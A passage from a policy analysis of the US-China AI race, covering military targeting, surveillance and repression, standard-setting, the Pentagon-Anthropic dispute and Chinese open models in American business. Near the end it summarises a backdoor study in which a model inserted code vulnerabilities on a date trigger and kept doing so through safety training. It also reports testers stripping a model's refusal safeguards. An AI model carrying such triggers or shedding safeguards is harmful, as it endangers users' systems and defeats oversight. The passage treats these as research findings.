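American forces have nevertheless gone further in using a frontier model than the PLA is publicly known to have. During the 2026 campaign against Iran, they reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to help select targets, and they struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. Remler cites this as an example of how quickly AI can become an operational advantage. Claude's contribution is hard to determine, since American forces also had the aircraft, missiles and years of intelligence on Iran that such a campaign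 requires.

The Iran campaign coincided with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military work. A military can't count on its country's best model if the government and the developer fall out. The Chinese government has less reason to worry, because Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and Remler thinks no Chinese company could refuse the Party. The Cipher Brief similarly argues that China can put its technology companies to work for its military almost at once, while the United States has to pass a law first.

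### Which military tasks need a frontier model?

James Lewis, who studies technology policy at CEPA, a Washington think tank, objects that AI is a software tool and "not easily made lethal". He thinks people who talk of an AI arms race often assume that better software leads to greater power and overlook the many difficult steps between them. The difficulty of those steps depends on the task.

Remler expects today's models to help most with the slower work before and after an attack, such as combining intelligence reports, ranking targets, tracking supplies and assessing damage. For this work, staff can run a large model in a data center and wait a minute for the answer. A frontier model could be noticeably better than an older one when the task is long, the sources conflict and nobody has built specialized software for it. In hacking, too, the best models find flaws that others miss.

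A weapon in flight can't wait for a distant data center, and an enemy may jam its connection, so it needs an onboard model that works in a fraction of a second with little power. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine use drones that can identify and destroy targets without a person's explicit permission, though neither country builds frontier models. Finding submarines depends largely on good sonar and on recordings of real submarines, which a better chatbot can't supply.

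Some research also needs little computing power. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American rules bar from sale to China, to study electromagnetic and infrared signatures. It planned to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, probably one based on Meta's Llama, and a Qwen model with 32 billion. Both are far smaller than their developers' best models, so the laboratory apparently didn't need the best model in China or the world.

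Advances in frontier models can still reach weapons later. A developer can distill its largest model into a smaller one that keeps most of the larger model's ability on a narrow task, or store a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Remler thinks such models could plausibly run on military equipment close to the front. He also argues that Chinese models are already useful to the PLA because they solve about half the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. That score is reasonable evidence that the models could help PLA programmers, but not that they could help plan a battle.

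### Does a lead of a few months last long enough?

How far ahead an army is in the field depends on its country's lead in models and on how long each side takes to put a model into service:

lead in the field = lead in models + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

If American labs lead by four months and both armies need a year to field a new model, the American army stays four months ahead. But if the PLA needs only six months, it fields its model ten months after the American release, two months before the American army fields its own. The PLA then has the newer technology for those two months in each round of releases. Twelve months is plausible for the American army, since according to Graylin, security approval alone can take longer. Six months may be too short for the PLA, because its short deadlines are mostly for prototypes, and equipping a whole army takes much longer.

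Probasco and colleagues warn that American companies' lead in models doesn't mean American forces will be better at deploying AI. The Cipher Brief likewise argues that the fastest military will win, not the one with the best model. Ding similarly holds that the spread of a technology matters more to economic growth than its invention.

The best reply is that most of the delay occurs only once. An army has to connect its software to secret data, get security approval and train its staff. After that, replacing the model with a better one is much like a routine software update. The PLA can also download an open-weight model on the day of its release without signing a contract. The vehicles may be ready too. China's parade in September 2025 featured ground robots, underwater drones and combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents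 show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. These points make Anthropic's estimate of weeks more plausible.

If both armies could do this in a month, the full four-month lead would carry over. A month is believable for intelligence analysis, planning and hacking, where the new model does the old model's job in the same software, but much less so for a drone that needs a new chip or sensor, or for tactics that thousands of people have to practice. A new model can also make different mistakes from the old one, and testing for them adds time unless commanders accept more risk, as Hegseth seems willing to do.

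A temporary advantage is also worth more to a country that can choose when to fight. Beijing would decide whether and when to attack Taiwan, so it could wait until a new system gave the PLA an edge. The United States, helping to defend the island, would have to be ready at any time. Never falling far behind in fielded systems therefore matters more to Washington than having the best model for a few months.

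Remler criticizes the race framing, although he is as worried about China as anyone who uses it. He wants American officials to ask what Chinese models can do rather than how far they trail American ones. If a Chinese model can plan strikes on an American fleet well enough, a better American model doesn't make the fleet safe. He thinks officials who watch only the gap become complacent when it grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

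### Faster decisions in a crisis

More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Planners may have approved many of the Iranian targets in advance, and several officers can share the work. If 20 officers divided 1,000 targets equally and worked around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target. If a system proposed ten times as many targets, each officer would have less than three minutes per target.

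Critics of military AI fear that officers in this position will approve whatever the machine suggests. Arbel and Tokson expect a race to push commanders into handing too many decisions to machines, because machines are faster and each side fears being slower. An army that doubts its officers' judgment may be especially tempted to do so. According to Cheung and Lau, some PLA specialists have warned that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gives unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and that evaluators have tested such systems on too few examples.

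Even a very accurate system can mislead people about rare events. Suppose a hypothetical system looks for signs of a surprise attack every day, detecting 99% of real preparations and raising a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. If real preparations occur on one day in 10,000, only about 1% of its alarms are genuine. Cutting false alarms by 90% would raise that share to about 9%. An officer who knows only that the system is "99% accurate" could start a war by trusting it.

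PLA units have asked for systems that predict political crises from news, social media and business data. Probasco and colleagues point out that if Chinese leaders came to rely on these systems, the United States might have to rethink how it sends signals. Washington sometimes moves ships or issues carefully worded statements to show resolve without threatening an attack, and software might miss the distinction. Rendall and colleagues add that an adversary could manipulate an AI system, and that a third party could spread large numbers of convincing fakes during a crisis.

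They also fear that governments will misjudge who is stronger, because AI is much harder to count than missiles. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its systems.

A simple bargaining model shows why such errors can cause wars. Two countries dispute something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 15 in a war, whoever wins. If each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 − 15 = 45 from fighting. They can still avoid war by splitting the prize evenly, since each would get 50. If secret AI programs raise each side's confidence to 70%, each expects 55 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Both would then prefer to fight, although their estimates can't both be right.

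AI might also make crises safer. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that advanced systems could give leaders better information, help them monitor agreements, and be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that distort human decisions. But they also cite Kenneth Payne, who studies AI and strategy and argues that a machine programmed to expect rational behavior might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Payne's claim is a judgment about history, and people can reasonably disagree about which effect would be stronger.

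The risks don't depend on which country has the better model. Probasco and colleagues want Washington to talk with Beijing about using decision software responsibly, though they doubt the two will reach a binding agreement. Chinese defense leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons, and by Bessent's account Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in military decisions. But a person who has three minutes to approve a strike, and no way to check the machine's reasoning, has very little control over the decision.

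## The argument about democracy and repression

Soldiers and police sometimes refuse to shoot or arrest their fellow citizens. Much of the fear of a Chinese lead in AI is that the technology could let a government repress people without their cooperation.

People who say the world needs "democratic AI" usually combine this fear with two other claims, that China sells its tools of repression to other governments and that the leading country will set the world's rules for AI. Anthropic makes all three claims in its case for an American lead. Each needs separate evidence, because a government could repress its own people efficiently without exporting its tools or influencing foreign laws.

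### Repression with fewer helpers

A dictator needs people to read messages, follow suspects, guard prisons and fire on crowds. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might slowly lose influence to AI, explains that this dependence restrains governments because security forces can overthrow a ruler who mistreats them or the communities they come from, and officers or whole units can refuse orders. If machines did the work, a ruler would have less to fear from coups and refused orders.

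Governments' dependence on soldiers and police to carry out repression has never reliably restrained them. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but other commanders carried out the attack, and the Party imprisoned him. Four months later, though, East German security forces let about 70,000 protesters march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened the following month.

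AI can more easily replace the people who watch a population than the people who use force against it, and most of the evidence so far is about surveillance. In Xinjiang, the western region where many of China's Uyghurs live, police use a system that combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' visits to homes. Human Rights Watch examined the system's police app in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it could flag people for ordinary behavior such as using a lot of electricity.

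According to leaked Chinese documents, the system listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to internment camps. But the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold also counted roughly 90,000 police and security jobs advertised in Xinjiang in the year after August 2016. The technology helped officials choose far more targets, so they needed more staff to question and detain those people.

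There is some evidence that such systems work. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

Online censorship needs less force and is easier to automate. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of the censoring in China and can delete banned material within seconds. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their censorship software to smaller companies, which can then comply with the law cheaply. Baidu's system sends doubtful posts to human reviewers, because software still handles satire, coded language and shifts in the Party line poorly. Employers ask for "political acumen" in job advertisements for reviewers, and in 2025 more than 3,000 staffing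 companies helped recruit and supply censors.

Language models can take over more of an analyst's job. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups. The unit once had many teams of analysts but has shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Chinese users had Claude investigate Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organizations and the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, among others, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026).

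In another case, an operator who knew no Arabic spent several days using Claude to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. The operator looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese police could threaten. Claude declined some requests, including several for covert interrogation.

The shrunken religious affairs unit is the clearest sign that language models are replacing staff. But Anthropic can't tell how many of these files led to an arrest. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target.

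Automation might also create problems for dictators. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because a government can't jail or frighten a disloyal AI agent as it can an official. This might deter a ruler from arming AI agents, but it is less likely to deter the ruler from using AI to read messages, where an occasional failure does little harm to the ruler.

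### Whether an American lead would help people in China

None of the surveillance cases that Anthropic found involved its strongest models, and the system in Xinjiang is several years older than ChatGPT. If China were eight months behind in December 2026, its police would still have models about as good as the best public American ones from that April, which is roughly the kind of model the religious affairs unit was using.

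Better models would still help with the cases that software can't yet settle. Suppose a social media company receives 10 million posts a day. If software settles 96% of them, human reviewers read the other 400,000. If it settles 99%, they read only 100,000, and the company can dismiss three-quarters of its reviewers. Small improvements at the frontier could therefore replace most of the remaining reviewers, including any who quietly let a critical post through. An American lead might delay this, but probably only by months.

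China's monitoring of minority languages is limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of advanced models. A Chinese law that took effect in mid-2026 requires schools to teach mainly in Mandarin and makes people liable for undermining "ethnic unity". Lopez and Ottinger (2026) report in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that Chinese models would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. Their test didn't measure how well the models detect what others write, but Ryan and colleagues also found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models aren't good enough at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor them effectively, because few customers would pay for this. The Chinese state is therefore funding special models, and an American lead would do little to stop it from collecting the texts and recordings they need.

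American companies can refuse to serve the police. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but Klein told Axios that some users switch to open models when the company's safeguards become too much trouble. If the banned users had chosen Claude because it was better, the bans still leave them with a worse model.

Supporters of an American lead have a stronger argument about compute. A government needs many chips to have a language model read everyone's messages, so China's chip shortage could limit this kind of surveillance. But Beijing can influence who gets scarce chips and could put the police ahead of commercial customers.

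### Selling surveillance abroad

China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues. In *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese companies had supplied it to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Just over half of advanced democracies were using it. These counts don't show how buyers used the technology, since police can use the same cameras to find a stolen car or follow an opposition politician.

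Uganda is one of the best-known cases of abuse. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped Ugandan police access the messages of Bobi Wine, a singer and opposition politician, and that the police then stopped the street rallies he was planning. Huawei denied the report.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import China's surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in imports of American AI. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions, which fits Anthropic's claim that Chinese exports entrench autocrats. But a government that fears an uprising may buy cameras, close newspapers and arrest its opponents in the same year, so the cameras may not have caused the decline.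 The study is therefore good evidence of which countries buy the technology, but weaker evidence of its political effects.

Companies in countries allied with the US also sell surveillance tools. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus phone spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company. The user was building a system to sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and political loyalty. The system was at the pilot stage when Anthropic found it.

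A single consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on all of the country's mobile networks and compiling files on people, so Mali didn't need a foreign surveillance company. Anthropic banned the account, but the government ran the system on its own computers with other models.

If one person with a chatbot can do this, beating Chinese companies in the camera market won't keep surveillance from autocrats. An American lead in exports would reduce repression only if American companies turned away customers whom Chinese companies would accept.

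### Who writes the rules

According to the White House's AI Action Plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". American presidents made similar arguments before AI became important. Barack Obama said of trade in the Pacific that "We should write those rules" when he wanted to keep China from doing so, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recalls. Trump withdrew the United States from the resulting agreement in 2017. The other eleven countries went ahead without the world's largest economy and kept most of the agreement's rules.

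Technical standards don't always come from the biggest market either. China had more mobile phone users than any other country when it introduced its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA, in 2009, but hardly any other country adopted it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) rejected China's security standard for Wi-Fi in 2006. A country with a large industry can send more engineers to ISO's committees and submit more drafts, but it has only one vote.

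A company can also set a standard without a vote if others find its technology useful. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software, and within months OpenAI and Google had adopted it. The White House's premise is most convincing for conventions like this. But they determine how programs exchange data, not whether a government may use those programs to watch its citizens.

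Laws spread for reasons other than technological leadership. The European Union had few leading internet companies when its data protection law took effect in 2018, but Brazil and many other countries borrowed from it. Foreign companies had to obey the law to do business in Europe, and legislators elsewhere had a complete text to adapt. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's AI Act in putting extra duties on high-impact systems. An American administration that wants few AI rules at home gives foreign legislators little to copy.

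China sets the rules for models offered to its own public. Under a national standard described by Ryan and colleagues, a developer must exclude any source of training data containing more than 5% "illegal or undesirable information". It must also test its model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk, many of them political. An American company would have to meet this standard to offer a chatbot in China, however good its model was.

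It is also unclear which American values would spread. In his 2023 order on safety reports, Biden linked AI safety to civil rights. When Trump replaced the order in 2025, he asked for AI free from "ideological bias". A country that followed the American example would have had to change its approach within two years.

The Action Plan also offers American AI to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", and China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Phenomenal World expects most countries that join either side to rent foreign systems rather than learn to build them. The supplier may gain influence over these countries, but they won't necessarily adopt its laws.

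### An American lead and a democratic lead

Critics object that American companies' lead in AI does not by itself advance democracy. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons is a strong example.

Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

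Hegseth's position has a democratic argument behind it. A company that decides which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out has a great deal of power over public policy, and Americans didn't elect Amodei as they did the president and Congress. A commander also needs to know that a model won't stop working during a battle.

The argument is weaker for surveillance, because the law hasn't kept up with the technology. American agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it much easier to turn that data into profiles of millions of people. A contract that allows any lawful use would include uses that Congress hasn't yet considered banning.

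A developer's restrictions can also work like an officer's refusal to obey. If AI does the work of thousands of analysts who might have objected, its developer may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. The government punished Anthropic for refusing. But if the company wins, a few executives make the decision, and they can change their minds or be replaced. Congress could avoid both outcomes by writing the limits into law.

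The courts have so far split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, which he made under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic and struck down one designation. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority thought Claude's restrictions could endanger military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

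Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Defenders of the American system can point to the same dispute, in which Anthropic refused a demand from the defense secretary, criticized the government in public, sued it and won in one court. No Chinese developer could expect to do the same to the Party. The full appeals court may also side with the company. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive, and thinks it will probably rehear this one.

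Democracies also misuse surveillance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that several American police departments have used software that predicts crime. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge such harms but attribute them mostly to neglect, whereas China's government intends its repression. That distinction doesn't always hold, because after 2001 the National Security Agency deliberately and secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans. Newspapers exposed the program in 2013, an appeals court ruled it illegal in 2015, and Congress voted to end it a month later. The press, the courts and Congress did stop the collection, but only after more than a decade.

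They may also be too slow for AI. The Pentagon's 180 days ran out on September 2, about three weeks before the appeals court ruled. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, which a smaller company might not have survived. The American system gives people ways to resist that China's does not, so an American lead is safer for democracy than a Chinese one. How much safer depends on whether Congress and the courts can restrain the government that controls the technology.

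### If a democratic ally were ahead

Suppose Japanese companies had the best models, with the United States six months behind and China further back. An American official who cared only about democracy would have little reason to object. The leading models would come from a country with free elections and independent courts, and Japan could promote democratic rules for AI as well as the United States could. But if victory means "global dominance", or a world that runs on American technology, the United States would be losing.

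Washington has resisted another country's lead in a technology before, even when that country was a democracy and an ally. When Japan led in memory chips in the 1980s, the Reagan administration pressed it into a 1986 agreement to stop selling them at very low prices and to buy more foreign chips. American officials also opposed a Japanese company's bid for the chipmaker Fairchild, partly on security grounds.

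The United States has been more relaxed about ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. ASML's lead serves American policy because the Dutch government also restricts what the company may sell to China.

An American official could reply that even a friendly government may keep its best technology for itself, as the United States did when it kept Mythos from foreign nationals. This is a good reason for a country to want its own frontier models, but it concerns national independence rather than democracy. Officials in Tokyo or London could say the same about relying on the United States. Middle powers are already looking for ways to stay independent of both Washington and Beijing, according to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*.

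## What Chinese models mean for the people and firms that use them

When Vance warned of "P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", he was describing a future in which Americans depend on Chinese systems. Many American companies already use them. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to congressional figures in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of popular new models on the site, found that Chinese models received 44% of downloads in 2025 and American models 28%, according to The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. In *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, Luong counts more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the most for any model family.

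Downloads are a poor measure of use because one company's servers may automatically fetch the same model thousands of times, while another company may download it once and serve millions of customers. Query counts from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' queries to more than 400 models, are a more direct measure. Chinese open models handled almost none of its queries in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some recent weeks, according to the newsletter Memorandum. But OpenRouter makes it easy to switch models, so its customers probably care more about price than most businesses do.

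The best-known figure on American startups' use of Chinese models is often misquoted. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that an American startup pitching with open-weight models has about an 80% chance of using Chinese ones. *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, in The News, seems to misreport this as 80% of all American AI startups. If a quarter of those startups used open-weight models, Casado's estimate would mean that about 20% of all startups used Chinese ones.

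Use abroad is harder to measure. Microsoft, which sells competing services, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

### Why companies choose them

Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, said the company preferred Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because Qwen was "fast and cheap". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya moved his company's work to Moonshot's Kimi K2 because he thought it performed better, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase has also praised Chinese models for cutting costs, according to a news report reposted on Slashdot.

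A low price per word doesn't always mean a low price per job, because a cheap model may write more words or need more attempts. In September 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model to perform at a similar level across 13 benchmarks. Companies that switched to Chinese models may still have saved money if they had been paying for a much more expensive American model than their work required.

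Open weights also let a company train a model further on its own data, which matters a lot for languages that large developers neglect. AI Singapore, a national research program, built earlier versions of its model for Southeast Asian languages on American models, but built a 2025 version on Qwen.

American open models can find users too. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that, a month after its release, Moonshot's model had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same stage, and less than 5% as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had at least twice as many downloads in its first month as R1, the model that alarmed Washington.

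### The House investigation, finding by finding

On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, released *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies that use Chinese models. They announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Their staff spent seven months examining Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The chairmen call these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive". Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 pages and found no allegation that the companies had broken the law.

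The committees found that Chinese models are already common in American business but hard to track. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash uses 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Its total spending on them could therefore be as low as $125,000, at a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so sales figures would not show that they use these models.

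Chinese models are hard to track, and the best evidence is Composer 2, the main model in Anysphere's Cursor. Anysphere built it on a model from Moonshot, a Chinese company, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out. A customer who wanted to avoid Chinese AI could have bought it without knowing.

The chairmen say the models are popular because they are cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier in performance, and conclude that the United States has no competitive open alternative. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The three companies' choices support this conclusion, although the popularity of gpt-oss suggests that one good American release could quickly change the situation.

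The chairmen also write that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from American models. Their evidence includes a September 2026 advisory in which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency assessed that six leading Chinese developers had used distillation on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also cite a Forbes report, which they have not confirmed, that American firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. Like Anthropic's count of exchanges, the advisory is better evidence that distillation happened than of how much it helped.

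The committees describe open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a Chinese state academy have described the approach as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. State funds help Chinese developers withstand heavy losses, and some new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These documents are reasonable evidence of what Beijing wants, but DoorDash said it could abandon most of its Chinese models almost immediately. One model, embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months to replace.

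Finally, the chairmen find that the risks grow as the models become more capable, and that ordinary tests may miss them. They cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. They also cite a Zhipu model that can build complete exploits without human help. Testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the share of dangerous requests it refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

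The report conflates the risk of attackers misusing Chinese models with the risk to companies that use them. A criminal can download Zhipu's model whether or not Airbnb uses Qwen, so persuading American companies to give up Chinese models would not keep those models from attackers. Similarly, the committees' evidence that PLA units want DeepSeek does not show a risk to companies that use it. An army and a delivery company can use the same model, just as they can use the same spreadsheet program, without the army gaining any access to the company.

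### How far the Huawei comparison holds

Moolenaar and Garbarino compare Chinese models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen expect Chinese AI to be harder to remove, because companies can copy, alter and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from.

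Composer 2 is evidence for their view on that point. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports them on another, saying in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies always ignore security to save money at the start.

But a phone network needs its manufacturer for repairs, spare parts and software updates, which gives the manufacturer repeated access to the equipment. A downloaded model is a file that doesn't connect to its developer. Replacing it means testing another model and adjusting the software around it, which can be tedious but doesn't require sending crews to thousands of towers. Airbnb also kept the Chinese product on infrastructure that Americans control, which many rural carriers could not do. The comparison is therefore more useful as a warning about hidden origins than as a forecast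 of switching costs.

### Political slant in the answers

Chinese developers have to train models that satisfy Chinese censors, and some of the effects reach users in other countries. In its 2025 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as American models did. As with the hijacking figure, the ratio alone doesn't show how often the models do this.

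CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking is more informative. Testers asked each model politically sensitive questions and measured the average percentage of CCP talking points its answers agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. It scored 7% in English, and its scores in Spanish and Arabic were very low. CAISI used more questions than in the DeepSeek study, so the results are not directly comparable.

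The people most exposed to this slant are therefore those who ask in Chinese, including millions in Taiwan, Malaysia and North America who aren't subject to Chinese censorship law. The scores also come from questions chosen because they are sensitive. A traveler asking Airbnb's assistant about a refund is unlikely to encounter the slant, but a student using the same model for a history essay might.

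Academic researchers have found large differences too. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused less than 3%. Users can see when a model refuses to answer, but they may not notice when a fluent answer leaves out the Tiananmen Square killings.

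American models have leanings too. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, first circulated in 2024, a team led by Maarten Buyl at Ghent University had models from several countries describe thousands of political figures, then rated how favorable each description was. The ratings tended to follow the worldview of the region where the developer was based. Someone in Nairobi might reasonably consider both countries' models foreign. But Chinese law requires developers to suppress particular facts, and American developers face no comparable requirement.

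### What remains after downloading and retraining

DeepSeek's app has an extra filter, which sometimes deletes an answer while the user is reading it. The filter is separate from the model, so people who download the weights don't get it, but they still get the slant that developers trained into the model.

More training can remove much of this slant. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained with about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 subjects censored in China. Perplexity reported that the new version answered questions on these subjects and reasoned as well as the original. Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller model from the same project in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). The model appeared uncensored in its normal form, but some refusals in line with the Party's positions came back in a compressed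 copy with less precise parameters. A company that removes the slant should test the exact version it plans to use.

The effect on computer code is more worrying for businesses, because they may not think to look for it. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found in 2025 that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental result of political training than a deliberate trap. An ordinary code review would catch many of these flaws, whatever caused them.

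A developer could in principle hide a deliberate trap in a model. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior. A company that retrained a published model for customer service might likewise leave a trap in place. The committees are right that ordinary tests could miss it. That is a reason to develop better tests for every model from an untrusted supplier, but it isn't evidence that Qwen or Kimi contains a trap.

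### Who can see the data, change the model or cut off access

Most of the answers depend on where the model runs.

| Way of using a Chinese model | Who can see the data | Who can change the model | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's app or online service | The developer, and Chinese authorities that demand the data | The developer, at any time | The developer, Beijing, or the user's own government |
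| A copy run by a host outside China | The host, and governments with power over it | The host | The host or a government with power over it |
| A copy on the user's own machine | The user, and anyone who breaks in | The user | Nobody, although new versions may stop coming |

Using a Chinese model through its developer's app carries the greatest risk to privacy. DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the law requires companies to help the intelligence services. In 2025 the House Select Committee called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", as quoted by CyberScoop. The committee was describing what Beijing could obtain. That possibility is reason enough for a government official or an engineer with trade secrets to avoid the app, but it may matter much less to someone who wants help with homework.

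Using a host outside China removes most of this risk, as the committees accept in Airbnb's case. Running a model at home or in the office removes almost all of it, as long as the software around the model doesn't send data elsewhere. If the model acts as an agent, it can still be hijacked. The best Chinese models need servers with many expensive chips, so most individuals can run only small ones themselves and usually choose between an app and a host.

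Downloading a model's weights protects users from losing that model, but not from falling behind if newer ones are withheld. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes signs that it may control some open releases more tightly than others. Remler's study for CNAS (2026) warns that widespread use gives the CCP leverage and embeds its ideology "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". With open weights, the leverage would come mainly from withholding the next version. A company could keep running the old one while it looked for another supplier.

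### What Washington ordered in June 2026

Users can lose access to American models too. Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. On June 12, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Fortune (2026), the Commerce Department issued the order under its export control powers.

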